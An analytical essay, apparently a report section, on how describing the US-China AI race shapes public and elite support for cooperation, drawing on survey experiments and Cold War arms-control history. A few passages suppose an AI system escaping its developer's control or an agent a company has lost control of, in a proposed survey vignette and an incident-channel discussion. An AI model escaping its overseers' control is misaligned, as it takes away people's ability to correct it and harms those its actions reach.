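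### Three ways to describe an AI race

The closest test of AI language, now old, comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), which reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. In the experiment, described in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles, while a control group read nothing more.

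All of them said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

| Message in the article | Person quoted | Agreement with investing more | Agreement with cooperating |
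|---|---|---|---|
| America should invest heavily to stay ahead | A senior National Security Council official | Little change | Little change |
| An arms race could raise the risk of catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Down 27 per cent | Little change |
| The same risk, with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people | Stephen Hawking | Little change | Little change |

The warning about war therefore made people less keen to arm but not noticeably keener to cooperate. Adding an appeal to common humanity didn't help. It is hard to say why, because the second and third articles differed both in content and in whom they quoted, and some readers may have trusted Musk more than Hawking on this subject.

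The one effect could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements give six tests. If none of the articles made any difference, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would still produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

The respondents' overall answers may be more useful than the effects of the articles. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both statements, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so wanting to cooperate with China barely predicted whether someone wanted to arm against it. A politician could truthfully claim public support for either policy. Respondents read two examples of cooperation, joint research and common safety standards. These amount to a common-practice agreement at most, and Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about a verified limit.

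Everyone in the experiment had read about an arms race, so it can't show how people would have answered if nobody had mentioned one. It also didn't test whether the effect lasted. Effects in surveys usually fade, particularly when people later hear the opposite argument. Newspaper opinion articles have had long-lasting effects in some experiments, and Zhang and Dafoe suggested trying those next. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment since ChatGPT appeared, although the danger has become less hypothetical since then.

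### Do shared values make power less frightening?

Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero (2007), in *Identity, Power, and Threat Perception*, tested two explanations of why people find some groups more threatening than others. Realists expect people to feel threatened when another group is stronger, while constructivists such as Wendt expect a shared identity to make them feel safer. Their experiments supported both: people felt more threatened when their own group was weaker and less threatened by a group they had something in common with. If this carries over to states, a friendlier description of China would make Americans feel less threatened, but China's growing power would still alarm them.

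Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested the effect of one kind of common ground, democracy, in experiments published in 2013. They asked 1,273 Americans and 762 Britons whether they would support a military strike to stop a country that was about to acquire nuclear weapons. Some people read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Support for a strike was about 11 percentage points lower among Americans, and 13 points lower among Britons, when the target was a democracy. Roughly two in five Americans still supported striking a democracy. People found the democracy less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking it.

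In Bell and Quek's experiment in China, *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2018), respondents were just as reluctant as people in Western democracies to use force against a democracy. This makes it harder to believe that the reluctance comes from democracies identifying with each other. The word "democracy" may mainly work as information, by suggesting that a country is less likely to attack. Or the Chinese respondents may have seen a similarity to their own country, since the Chinese government calls its system a democracy and many Chinese people tell pollsters that they agree.

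The label can also lead people to make other assumptions. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey showed in 2018 that people who read that an unnamed country is democratic also tend to assume things about its location and allies. This is a general problem for experiments on identity. Calling China a "partner" in AI safety may change people's beliefs about its recent behaviour, so any extra support for cooperation wouldn't necessarily come from a change in how people see themselves.

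### What if a government changes how it describes itself?

Some of the best evidence comes from China, where researchers have varied what the government says about its concessions. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, used a 2015 survey experiment to test how Chinese leaders could make concessions in a territorial dispute without losing public approval. Invoking China's "peaceful identity" helped, but so did citing the harm conflict would do to China's development, accepting United Nations mediation, or using economic sanctions instead of force. Approval fell below the baseline only when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks.

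A Chinese leader who wanted to accept a limit on AI could therefore say that peaceful countries show restraint, but he would also have good arguments unrelated to identity. His bigger problem would be an American president boasting that pressure had forced him into it. A later experiment by Koo and Quek, *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), found something similar during the US-China trade war. The Chinese government could reduce the political damage from backing down by presenting it as a win, but American claims of a win could undermine this, even if America was the one backing down. Fact sheets that present every deal with China as an American victory may have the same effect.

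Chan and Quek (2024), in *Managing Nationalism*, tested the kinds of persuasion the Chinese government uses to contain anger at foreigners. These made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt about it. This is small but direct evidence that cooperation doesn't require a change of identity first. Highly patriotic people were less persuaded unless they knew the government was trying to persuade them. That looks more like loyalty than a change of mind, so their support might vanish if the official line changed.

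### What do the two publics want from AI?

Americans like the idea of leading in AI, though perhaps less than their politicians do. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of adults consider it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Pew surveyed a nationally representative panel in late June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a higher figure, of more than half. RAND also points out that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's American stores after its release in January 2025, so many people who want the United States to beat China in AI seem happy to use Chinese AI.

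Trump's claim that America is "leading China, and all others" has not convinced the public either. In a Pew survey, three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, and many weren't sure. Zhang and Dafoe reported a narrower gap in 2019, when 52 per cent rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world and 46 per cent rated America's that highly. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, because Pew asked people to compare the two countries, while Zhang and Dafoe had each person rate only one.

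None of these questions is about an agreement with China, and someone can want America to lead and also want a treaty. When pollsters mention a downside of racing, the answers are different. A poll that TIME reported found that a large majority of American voters were sceptical of the argument that the country should race ahead without domestic regulation to compete with China. But this is support for rules at home, which a voter could favour while opposing any deal with Beijing.

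There seems to be no comparable national poll from 2025 or 2026 on what Chinese people think about cooperating with America on AI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, and 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society. These are China's two most prestigious universities, so their students may well run its AI companies one day, but they don't represent the Chinese public.

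The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* found the Chinese public divided on global leadership in general, with many people wanting China to play a dominant role. Two-thirds of Americans preferred to share leadership in 2023, and only 22 per cent wanted their country to dominate. The two governments talk about AI in almost the opposite way, with Xi praising joint effort and Trump praising leadership by a single country.

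People polled in China may also not feel free to answer honestly. Researchers can partly get around this with a *list experiment*. One group sees three harmless statements and says only how many it agrees with. A second group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60 per cent must agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has had to say so. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents approved of the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments.

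Exaggerated answers distort survey experiments less than ordinary polls, because if everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the difference between groups remains correct. The difference is no longer correct if one text makes people more cautious than another, as a paragraph attributed to Xi probably would.

### Do officials think like the public?

Public surveys are a better guide to how treaty negotiators think than the negotiators' far greater knowledge might suggest. Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) combined 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists overstate the gap between the two. Leaving decisions to a group doesn't prevent bias either. In three large experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour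 conflict, including valuing an offer less because the other side made it.

Officials can also be wrong about what voters would accept. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer, Busby and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign-policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. An official who privately favours an AI agreement might drop the idea because they wrongly expect a public backlash.

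Foreign-policy professionals in Washington disagree about China more than their public language suggests. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 of them and surveyed nearly 500. They found a noticeable range of views, but many people described "groupthink" or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, also challenge the idea that Americans agree about competing with China.

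If some experts sound tougher than they are, a president who softened his language might find more support than he expected. But it would also be harder to infer identity from public statements, because some experts would be expressing hostility to help their careers. None of these studies covers the few people who decide China's AI policy.

### Could AI itself become the common enemy?

A more ambitious proposal is to present AI as a danger to everyone, so that it replaces the rival as the main threat. The idea has a famous precedent in a 1954 psychology experiment, in which Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma and had them compete in two groups until they raided each other's cabins. The groups became friendlier after they had to solve problems together, such as a failed water supply. But the psychologist Gina Perry later found that Sherif had abandoned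 a similar experiment a year earlier because the boys refused to turn on each other, so boys at camp may be easier to reconcile than the published study suggests.

Ronald Reagan took the idea further in 1985, when he said he had told Mikhail Gorbachev how quickly their countries would forget their differences if aliens attacked. Aliens would have been an outside threat, but American and Chinese companies are building AI themselves, and each government hopes to gain from its own country's AI. A warning that AI is dangerous can therefore easily turn into a warning that the other country's AI is dangerous, which is roughly what Bessent said about Chinese models in November.

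Nuclear weapons are the nearest real test. Political scientists call the attempt to present something as a threat to all humanity *macrosecuritisation*, and in *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall examines why it failed for the bomb. His summary of the article gives two reasons. First, when the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Second, by the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb, which made it very hard to give up.

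The second reason is that many people believe nuclear weapons prevent major wars. The weapons make such wars less frequent but much worse when they happen. If deterrence had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of failure would be about 4 per cent over a four-year presidential term and 63 per cent over a century. A president gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the risk to his successors, who will face the same choice.

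Frightening the public doesn't necessarily change this. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues reported in 1986 that people saw it as a worry for the distant future or as something they could do nothing about. Polls that measure only fear of AI could mislead in the same way.

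Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, think the problem is more fundamental than bad incentives. They studied the atomic-control talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They argue that warning of humanity's end calls into question whether a world of sovereign states can continue, and that policymakers who work for those states tend to treat the danger as something the world can live with indefinitely. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, similarly complains that governments have put maintaining the nuclear order ahead of removing the threat of nuclear war.

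AI could go the same way. Rendall borrows a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who liken AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung that is, so one more step always looks tempting. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, as they did about the bomb in 1945, and companies and armies are coming to depend on the technology in the meantime.

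One reason to be more hopeful about AI is that it can produce accidents that are alarming without being catastrophic, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. These may make the danger feel more immediate than nuclear war has for most people. Washington and Beijing had promised a dialogue in May, two months before the break-in, so it doesn't explain why they started talking, but it may have made an incident channel easier to agree on.

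Warnings about AI might increase support for cooperation even if people still see the rival as the main threat. In the earlier race model, a government that thinks it would probably lose control of its AI has less reason to race, however much it dislikes the other side. To test whether voters reason this way, researchers could have one group read about an AI system that escaped its developer's control and another read the same story with a Chinese developer. They could then ask both groups whether they support a limit that inspectors could check. Much lower support in the second group would suggest that those readers saw the escape as a threat from China rather than a danger to both countries.

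## Have rivals limited arms without changing how they describe themselves?

The United States and the Soviet Union limited several kinds of nuclear weapon while each was telling its people that the other's system was oppressive and doomed. These agreements are better evidence about governments than survey experiments are, because leaders signed them and faced the consequences. They show that rivals can accept binding limits while still calling each other enemies. But the Soviet Union accepted its most intrusive inspections only after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to describe its purposes differently, and scholars still disagree about whether he acted because of new ideas or because the country was running out of money.

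### A telegraph line and a test ban, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the White House and the Kremlin could take hours to arrive. Eight months later the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter line, soon known as the hotline. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required each side to write in its own language, give the other four sets of machines and pay part of the cost of the cable, but it did not require either to give up any weapons.

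Critics complain that nobody has defined an AI "incident", and they could have made a similar complaint about the hotline. An American working paper of December 1962 argued that the two sides didn't need to list every possible use in advance, though it suggested keeping the line for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. This worked well enough in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when Washington used the line to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. But the president knew where his own fleet was, whereas a government whose AI company had lost control of an agent might find out only when a foreign victim complained, so it would have a greater need for rules written beforehand.

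The United States and the Soviet Union improved their hotline even when relations were very bad. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In July 1984 the two governments agreed to add fax machines to the line so that leaders could send each other maps and charts, according to the U.S. Department of State's introduction to the agreement.

A ban on nuclear tests was much harder to negotiate. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water* describes eight years of effort, in which the most persistent problem was how to check compliance. In 1958 experts from both sides designed a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships, with on-site inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory.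 The United States eventually said it could accept seven, but the Soviet Union rejected that number.

In 1963 the negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. They banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which both sides thought they could already detect without sending anyone into the other's territory. The final talks in Moscow took ten days.

This is probably the most useful comparison in the Cold War record, because the same leaders, with the same opinions of each other, took part in both negotiations. They failed to agree where checking required foreign inspectors and succeeded where it didn't, as one would expect if verification was the main obstacle. Soviet leaders may have refused inspectors because they thought of all Westerners as spies, which would support the identity explanation. But they also had a military reason for secrecy, since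 inspectors might have seen how few long-range missiles they had.

The United States and the Soviet Union still treated each other as enemies. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, but in the same speech he called communism "profoundly repugnant". Sixteen days later, he told a crowd in West Berlin that anyone who thought the West could work with the communists should come to Berlin. Khrushchev proposed the partial ban on nuclear tests the following week.

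Khrushchev had, however, already dropped one hostile doctrine in 1956, when he announced that war between the capitalist and communist worlds was no longer inevitable. A Soviet leader who still thought war was inevitable might have seen little point in a test ban. China's leaders thought Khrushchev had become too conciliatory, and denounced the treaty as a fraud. The ban therefore followed a change in Soviet ideas about war, but not in whom the Soviet Union regarded as its enemy.

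The treaty has lasted more than sixty years, partly because it required so little. The National Security Archive calls it a public health success because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but adds that it made underground testing routine, which helped them keep developing weapons.

### Moscow, May 1972

In 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements limiting their countries' missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each to shoot down incoming missiles. An interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, often called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's, so neither had to admit inspectors. Brezhnev hosted Nixon for the signing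 even though Nixon had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, less than three weeks earlier.

The two leaders also signed Basic Principles to govern relations between their countries. The first principle, in the copy published by Japan's foreign ministry, is that differences in ideology and social systems are "not obstacles to the bilateral development of normal relations". The principles did not require either country to renounce its ideology. Nixon told Soviet television viewers that the two countries would sometimes compete but need never be enemies. Brezhnev later told his party that détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, did nothing to abolish the laws of class struggle.

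The Basic Principles did little to restrain either country. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviet Union drafted them, the United States accepted them without significant changes, and they "papered over" the conflicts of interest central to the rivalry. The leaders had promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations, but during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert because it feared that Soviet troops might intervene. The ABM Treaty survived that crisis and lasted until 2002.

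But the words may also have mattered to Moscow because they treated the Soviet Union as an equal, which its leaders had long wanted from Washington. In *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, Georgy Arbatov, the Soviet Union's leading specialist on America, described the Basic Principles as the most important of the new documents because in them the United States accepted peaceful coexistence as the basis for relations. In 1973 the two governments recognised each other's "equal security interests" in a text held by the United Nations. This recognition suited how the Soviet Union already saw itself and may have made the arms limits easier to accept.

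The limits had serious gaps. SALT I froze launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each. In the 1973 text they said they aimed to sign a permanent agreement the following year, but they didn't sign SALT I's successor until 1979, and the US Senate never approved it. American satellites also found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty, but detecting it didn't make the Soviet government take it down. The government denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989.

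### Shanghai, February 1972

Three months before the Moscow summit, Nixon visited China, which had spent more than twenty years calling the United States its worst enemy. In the Shanghai Communiqué, each government set out its own position, and the Chinese side called for all foreign troops to go home, which in 1972 applied above all to the Americans in Vietnam. *Joint Statement Following Discussions with Leaders of the People's Republic of China*, the version published by Teaching American History, also records that the two sides acknowledged "essential differences" in their social systems and foreign policies before agreeing on principles of conduct.

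The communiqué did not limit arms, though Washington stated its ultimate aim of withdrawing its forces from Taiwan. It shows that two governments can greatly change their relationship without agreeing about what either of them is. But they had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, which Nixon hoped to keep from attacking China, according to the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Finding Mutual Respect*. The United States and China have no common enemy today, unless AI itself becomes one.

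### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, went further than these agreements by banning a whole class of weapon. It had no inspectors, but a country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nixon had already given up America's biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a country with nuclear weapons.

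The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

It is hard to know whether ambition or fear was behind the violation. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior scientists, later said he had believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. The visit convinced him that he had been wrong, which nearly two decades of American promises had failed to do, and he emigrated the following year. However, the Soviet Union was about to dissolve when he made the visit, which may have made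 it easier for him to change his mind.

### Inspectors at the factory gate, 1987

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 of them and the Soviet Union 1,846.

The inspections were a bigger break with the past. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both sides could also inspect missile bases at short notice. Twenty-five years earlier, Moscow had refused to allow more than three inspections a year.

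Gorbachev changed how he described his country before he signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. In February 1986 he told a party congress that security could only be mutual, meaning that the Soviet Union could not become safe by making America less safe. Reagan's public language softened later. In June 1987 he was still demanding in Berlin that Gorbachev tear down the wall. In May 1988, after the treaty was signed, he said in Moscow that his "evil empire" remark belonged to another era.

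| Agreement | What the two sides accepted | How they checked | How they described each other | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct line between leaders | Nothing to check | As enemies, though Kennedy's tone had softened | Since 1963, with upgrades in 1971, 1984 and 1988 |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | No tests except underground | Detection from outside | The same | Still in force |
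| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Very few missile defences | Satellites | As rivals who could coexist | Until 2002 |
| SALT I, 1972 | A freeze on missile launchers | Satellites | The same | Five years, then informally until 1986 |
| Shanghai Communiqué, 1972 | Principles of conduct, no limit on arms | Nothing to check | As countries with "essential differences" | Both still cite it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | No inspections | As in the ABM Treaty | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
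| INF Treaty, 1987 | No intermediate-range missiles on land | Inspectors on site | The Soviet description had changed, the American one much less | Until 2019 |

### Did Gorbachev change his mind or run out of money?

Gorbachev's "new thinking" best supports the view that deeper agreements require a change of identity. He stopped treating world politics mainly as a struggle between classes and spoke of interests common to all humanity. Alexander Wendt's 1992 article on anarchy used him as an example of how a state could escape a hostile relationship. Soviet leaders questioned commitments they had taken for granted, considered how their own conduct had kept the West hostile, and then made concessions large enough to change how the West behaved towards them. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on the United States, often told Americans that Moscow was about to deprive them of an enemy.

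In *Ideas Do Not Float Freely* (1994), the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen traced Moscow's new ideas to a network of European social democrats, peace researchers, American arms controllers and analysts in Soviet institutes. Arbatov, for example, served on an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, whose 1982 report popularised the idea of "common security". In Risse-Kappen's account, these ideas had little effect until Gorbachev came to power. Because Soviet decision-making was so centralised, analysts needed to persuade only the leader, and policy could then change very fast. In the United States, advocates of similar ideas had to win over Congress, the Pentagon and a sceptical president.

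*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) argued that economic decline explains most of what these accounts attribute to ideas. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. The Soviet military consumed 15 to 20 per cent of national output, at least four times the American share. Soviet generals worried that the next weapons would depend on electronics, and in 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers while the United States made nearly 8.7 million. Western companies were also sharing research and spreading production across the world, so the Soviet Union's isolation was putting it further behind.

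Soviet leaders knew about the decline. On 4 October 1986, a week before he met Reagan in Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that if a new round of the arms race began, "we will lose it, because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Retrenchment had begun before Gorbachev. In 1980 and 1981, Brezhnev and his colleagues ruled out sending troops to put down the Solidarity movement in Poland because they thought the Soviet Union couldn't afford it. If leaders with very different ideas pulled back in response to the same costs, their ideas may have mattered less than they seemed to.

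English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, replied that Brooks and Wohlforth had favoured material causes over the influence of Gorbachev and the new thinkers. English accepted that decline was a necessary cause of reform, but thought most of the old leadership would have muddled through indefinitely. The new thinkers had ideals, and many hard-liners resisted them. Some of the ideas were older than the economic trouble. According to *Rethinking New Thinking* (2001), a review in the magazine *America*, English's book on their origins describes a society that kept rethinking its past and future after the political thaw ended in the mid-1960s. Soviet growth worsened sharply about ten years later.

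English also observed that Gorbachev stressed economic necessity because it was the best way to sell his proposals to committed old thinkers. His remarks to the Politburo are therefore weaker evidence of his motives, since a leader who wanted to end the Cold War for moral reasons would have told that audience much the same thing.

In their rejoinder, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) said they had never claimed that decline made retrenchment inevitable, only that retrenchment was the most likely response. They were less interested in where the ideas came from than in why sceptics accepted them. They also challenged English to name an alternative that Soviet hard-liners would have followed. Even Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in 1991, said there had been none.

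English's best candidate was a plan that General Makhmut Gareev described in an interview. Gareev and his superior, Nikolai Ogarkov, wanted to drop costly allies in poor countries, stop matching the United States weapon for weapon, and stay out of Afghanistan. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that this plan was also a form of retrenchment. Their reply works well for explaining why the Soviet Union cut its commitments, but less well for explaining why it let foreigners into its missile factories. Gareev also wanted a crash programme in military electronics, and a government that followed his plan might have saved money while still keeping inspectors out.

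The timing of the INF Treaty fits poorly with Brooks and Wohlforth's argument too. They date the radical turn in Gorbachev's foreign policy to 1988, when his attempt to speed up the economy had clearly failed and the budget deficit had reached 8.8 per cent of national output, but he had signed the treaty in December 1987. That date also fits poorly with the view that identity had to change first, since they find that even many of the most progressive new thinkers didn't completely abandon their old stereotypes until 1988 or 1989.

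Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, thinks a persuasive account has to include both the leaders and the economic and social forces around them. The earlier example of a state attached to its rivalry shows how the two could combine. Mutual restraint was worth 4 − c, where c was what the state lost by giving up the rivalry, and a mutual race was worth 2. If c is 2.5, restraint is worth only 1.5, so the state refuses even a perfectly verified limit. If economic decline then cuts the value of racing from 2 to 1, the state will sign, although it is just as attached to the rivalry as before. New ideas could also lead it to sign by lowering c to 1.5. The Soviet Union went through economic decline and a change in ideas at about the same time, which is why historians find their effects so hard to separate.

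### Do new stories about the rival come last?

Charles Kupchan's *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) compares many more cases, going back as far as the thirteenth century, and finds a common sequence. A state with too many rivals makes a concession to one, hoping to end the rivalry. The rival responds with restraint, and the two start to expect restraint from each other. Trade and personal contacts then grow, and finally politicians and writers on both sides describe the two countries as friends. In this account, a new self-description is mostly a result of cooperation.

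His clearest example is Britain and the United States. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland threatened to impose a border between Venezuela and British Guiana. Britain already had trouble with Germany, France and Russia, so it agreed to arbitration. Over the next decade it let the Americans build and control a canal across Central America, and it withdrew much of its fleet from the region. War between the two countries gradually became unthinkable.

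But the stages overlapped. In January 1896, when the quarrel was only weeks old, the British politician Arthur Balfour said that war with the United States would have some of the "unnatural horror of a civil war". Britain may have found it easier to make concessions to a country that many British leaders already thought of as family. Kupchan himself says that similar cultures, compatible social orders and governments that accept limits on their own power help to produce lasting peace. The United States and China would do badly on all three. But Kupchan is explaining how two countries stop expecting war altogether, which is far more than they need to do to agree on arms limits. The 1972 agreements, for example, went no further than mutual restraint.

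Evelyn Goh's *Constructing the U.S. Rapprochement with China, 1961–1974* (2005) is a stronger challenge to his order. The usual explanation for Nixon's visit is that he wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Goh found that American officials and academics had spent most of the 1960s arguing about what sort of country China was. Some had stopped seeing only a "Red Menace" and begun to see a weaker, more cautious power that the United States could deal with. At Senate hearings in 1966, the China scholar A. Doak Barnett recommended "containment without isolation", and Nixon himself wrote the next year that the world could not exclude China forever. So when Chinese and Soviet troops clashed in 1969, American officials already had an alternative policy to consider.

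Kupchan and Goh can both be right because they are mostly describing different people. The new image of China spread first among specialists and officials, while the public story changed much later. The gap was even more striking in China, where Mao publicly called on the people of the world in May 1970 to defeat the "US aggressors and all their running dogs" and received Nixon in his study 21 months later. The Americans Goh describes had also changed their minds about China while still regarding the United States as the leader of the free world. A government may need to revise its expectations of a rival before it takes a risk, but that is a much smaller change than revising how it sees itself.

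### How experts made arms control respectable

Arms limits also depend on someone first having the idea. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) describes how American strategists, many of them at RAND, Harvard and MIT, developed the modern idea of arms control in the late 1950s. Earlier campaigners had wanted disarmament, but strategists such as Thomas Schelling argued that two enemies who meant to stay armed could still agree to make a surprise attack less tempting. Several of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and they explained the idea to Soviet scientists at private conferences and later to Soviet officials in negotiations.

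In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, arguing that they would lead each side to build more missiles to overcome them. Kosygin was indignant, because he thought a weapon that only protected people was obviously moral. Five years later Moscow signed a treaty based on McNamara's reasoning. Cost and America's lead in the technology probably helped to persuade it, so the treaty doesn't prove that the experts won the argument. But it is hard to see how the two governments would have agreed on such a treaty if nobody on the Soviet side had understood why a defence could be dangerous.

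Both groups of experts could keep seeing the other country as the enemy. This makes Adler's case more encouraging for AI than Gorbachev's, since scientists can teach each other what makes an AI race dangerous without waiting for a leader to change how he sees his country. So far, though, they have less to teach. Schelling and his colleagues could explain why a submarine missile was less threatening than a missile shield, but AI researchers haven't agreed on which systems make a race safer.

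### Starting, deepening and keeping an agreement

The cases are most useful for understanding how agreements start. Hostile governments installed a hotline, banned most kinds of nuclear test and limited missile defences. In each case both sides wanted to avoid a particular danger, and either there was no compliance to check or each could check the other's from outside its territory.

It is much less clear what it takes to go further. Only one of these agreements put inspectors on site, and it came after a change in Soviet identity, which might mean that such a change is necessary. But it also came after an economic decline and the arrival of an energetic new leader, and a single case can't show which of these made the difference. At least the two governments didn't need to change together, since Reagan, who had demanded the inspections, accepted them while still describing the Soviet Union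 much as before.

A friendlier relationship doesn't always preserve an arms agreement. When George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, he argued that the hostility behind it was gone and that terrorists and smaller states now posed the greater danger. Improved relations had removed the reason for a limit that had survived the worst US-Soviet tensions of the 1980s. The INF Treaty, by contrast, ended after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and withdrew in 2019. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2001. Russia might have cheated anyway, but continued inspections would probably have made that harder.

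A handful of agreements between rivals is weak evidence of how much hostility hinders arms control, since these agreements are famous largely because governments signed them. Suppose that friendly governments reach an agreement in half of their attempts and hostile ones in a tenth. After 50 attempts, hostile governments would still have about five agreements, and a list of those five would make hostility look harmless. A fair test would include failures, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy and the comprehensive test ban that negotiators gave up in 1963. The successful agreements show that hostile governments can limit arms, but not how much hostility reduces their chances of doing so.

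AI also differs from the nuclear weapons that Washington and Moscow limited. Fallout could reveal a nuclear test, and satellites could photograph missile silos. Governments owned those weapons, and by 1972 each superpower had enough of them to withstand cheating by the other for a while. A company can train a dangerous AI model in a building that looks like any other data centre, and some officials expect even a short lead to be decisive. In these respects AI is closer to biological weapons, which a state can develop in ordinary-looking laboratories with equipment that also makes vaccines. The superpowers agreed to ban biological weapons without inspections, and the Soviet Union violated the ban for almost twenty years.

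## Have disputes over wording blocked US-China talks?

There is little sign that disputes over wording have kept US and Chinese officials from meeting, though the disputes make it harder to tell what the two governments agreed on. Washington and Beijing have argued for years about what to call their relationship, and since September 2026 they have used different names for the technology they are discussing.

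The Biden administration described the relationship as a strategic competition that both sides should manage responsibly. Beijing rejected this description. In March 2023 Foreign Minister Qin Gang said that Washington's "competition" was really an effort to contain and suppress China. Beijing also had a practical reason to object, because agreeing that the two countries were competing would have weakened its position when it complained about competitive measures such as withholding chips.

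Xi made the same objection in November 2023, when he told American business leaders in San Francisco that treating China as the main competitor would lead to misguided policies. Earlier that day, at Woodside, he and Biden had agreed to hold talks on AI.

The Geneva talks went ahead the following May, although neither side had given way on the label. Watson (2024), in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, called them "candid and constructive", and the Chinese side called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That August, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, still spoke of competition in the meetings where the two sides agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*.

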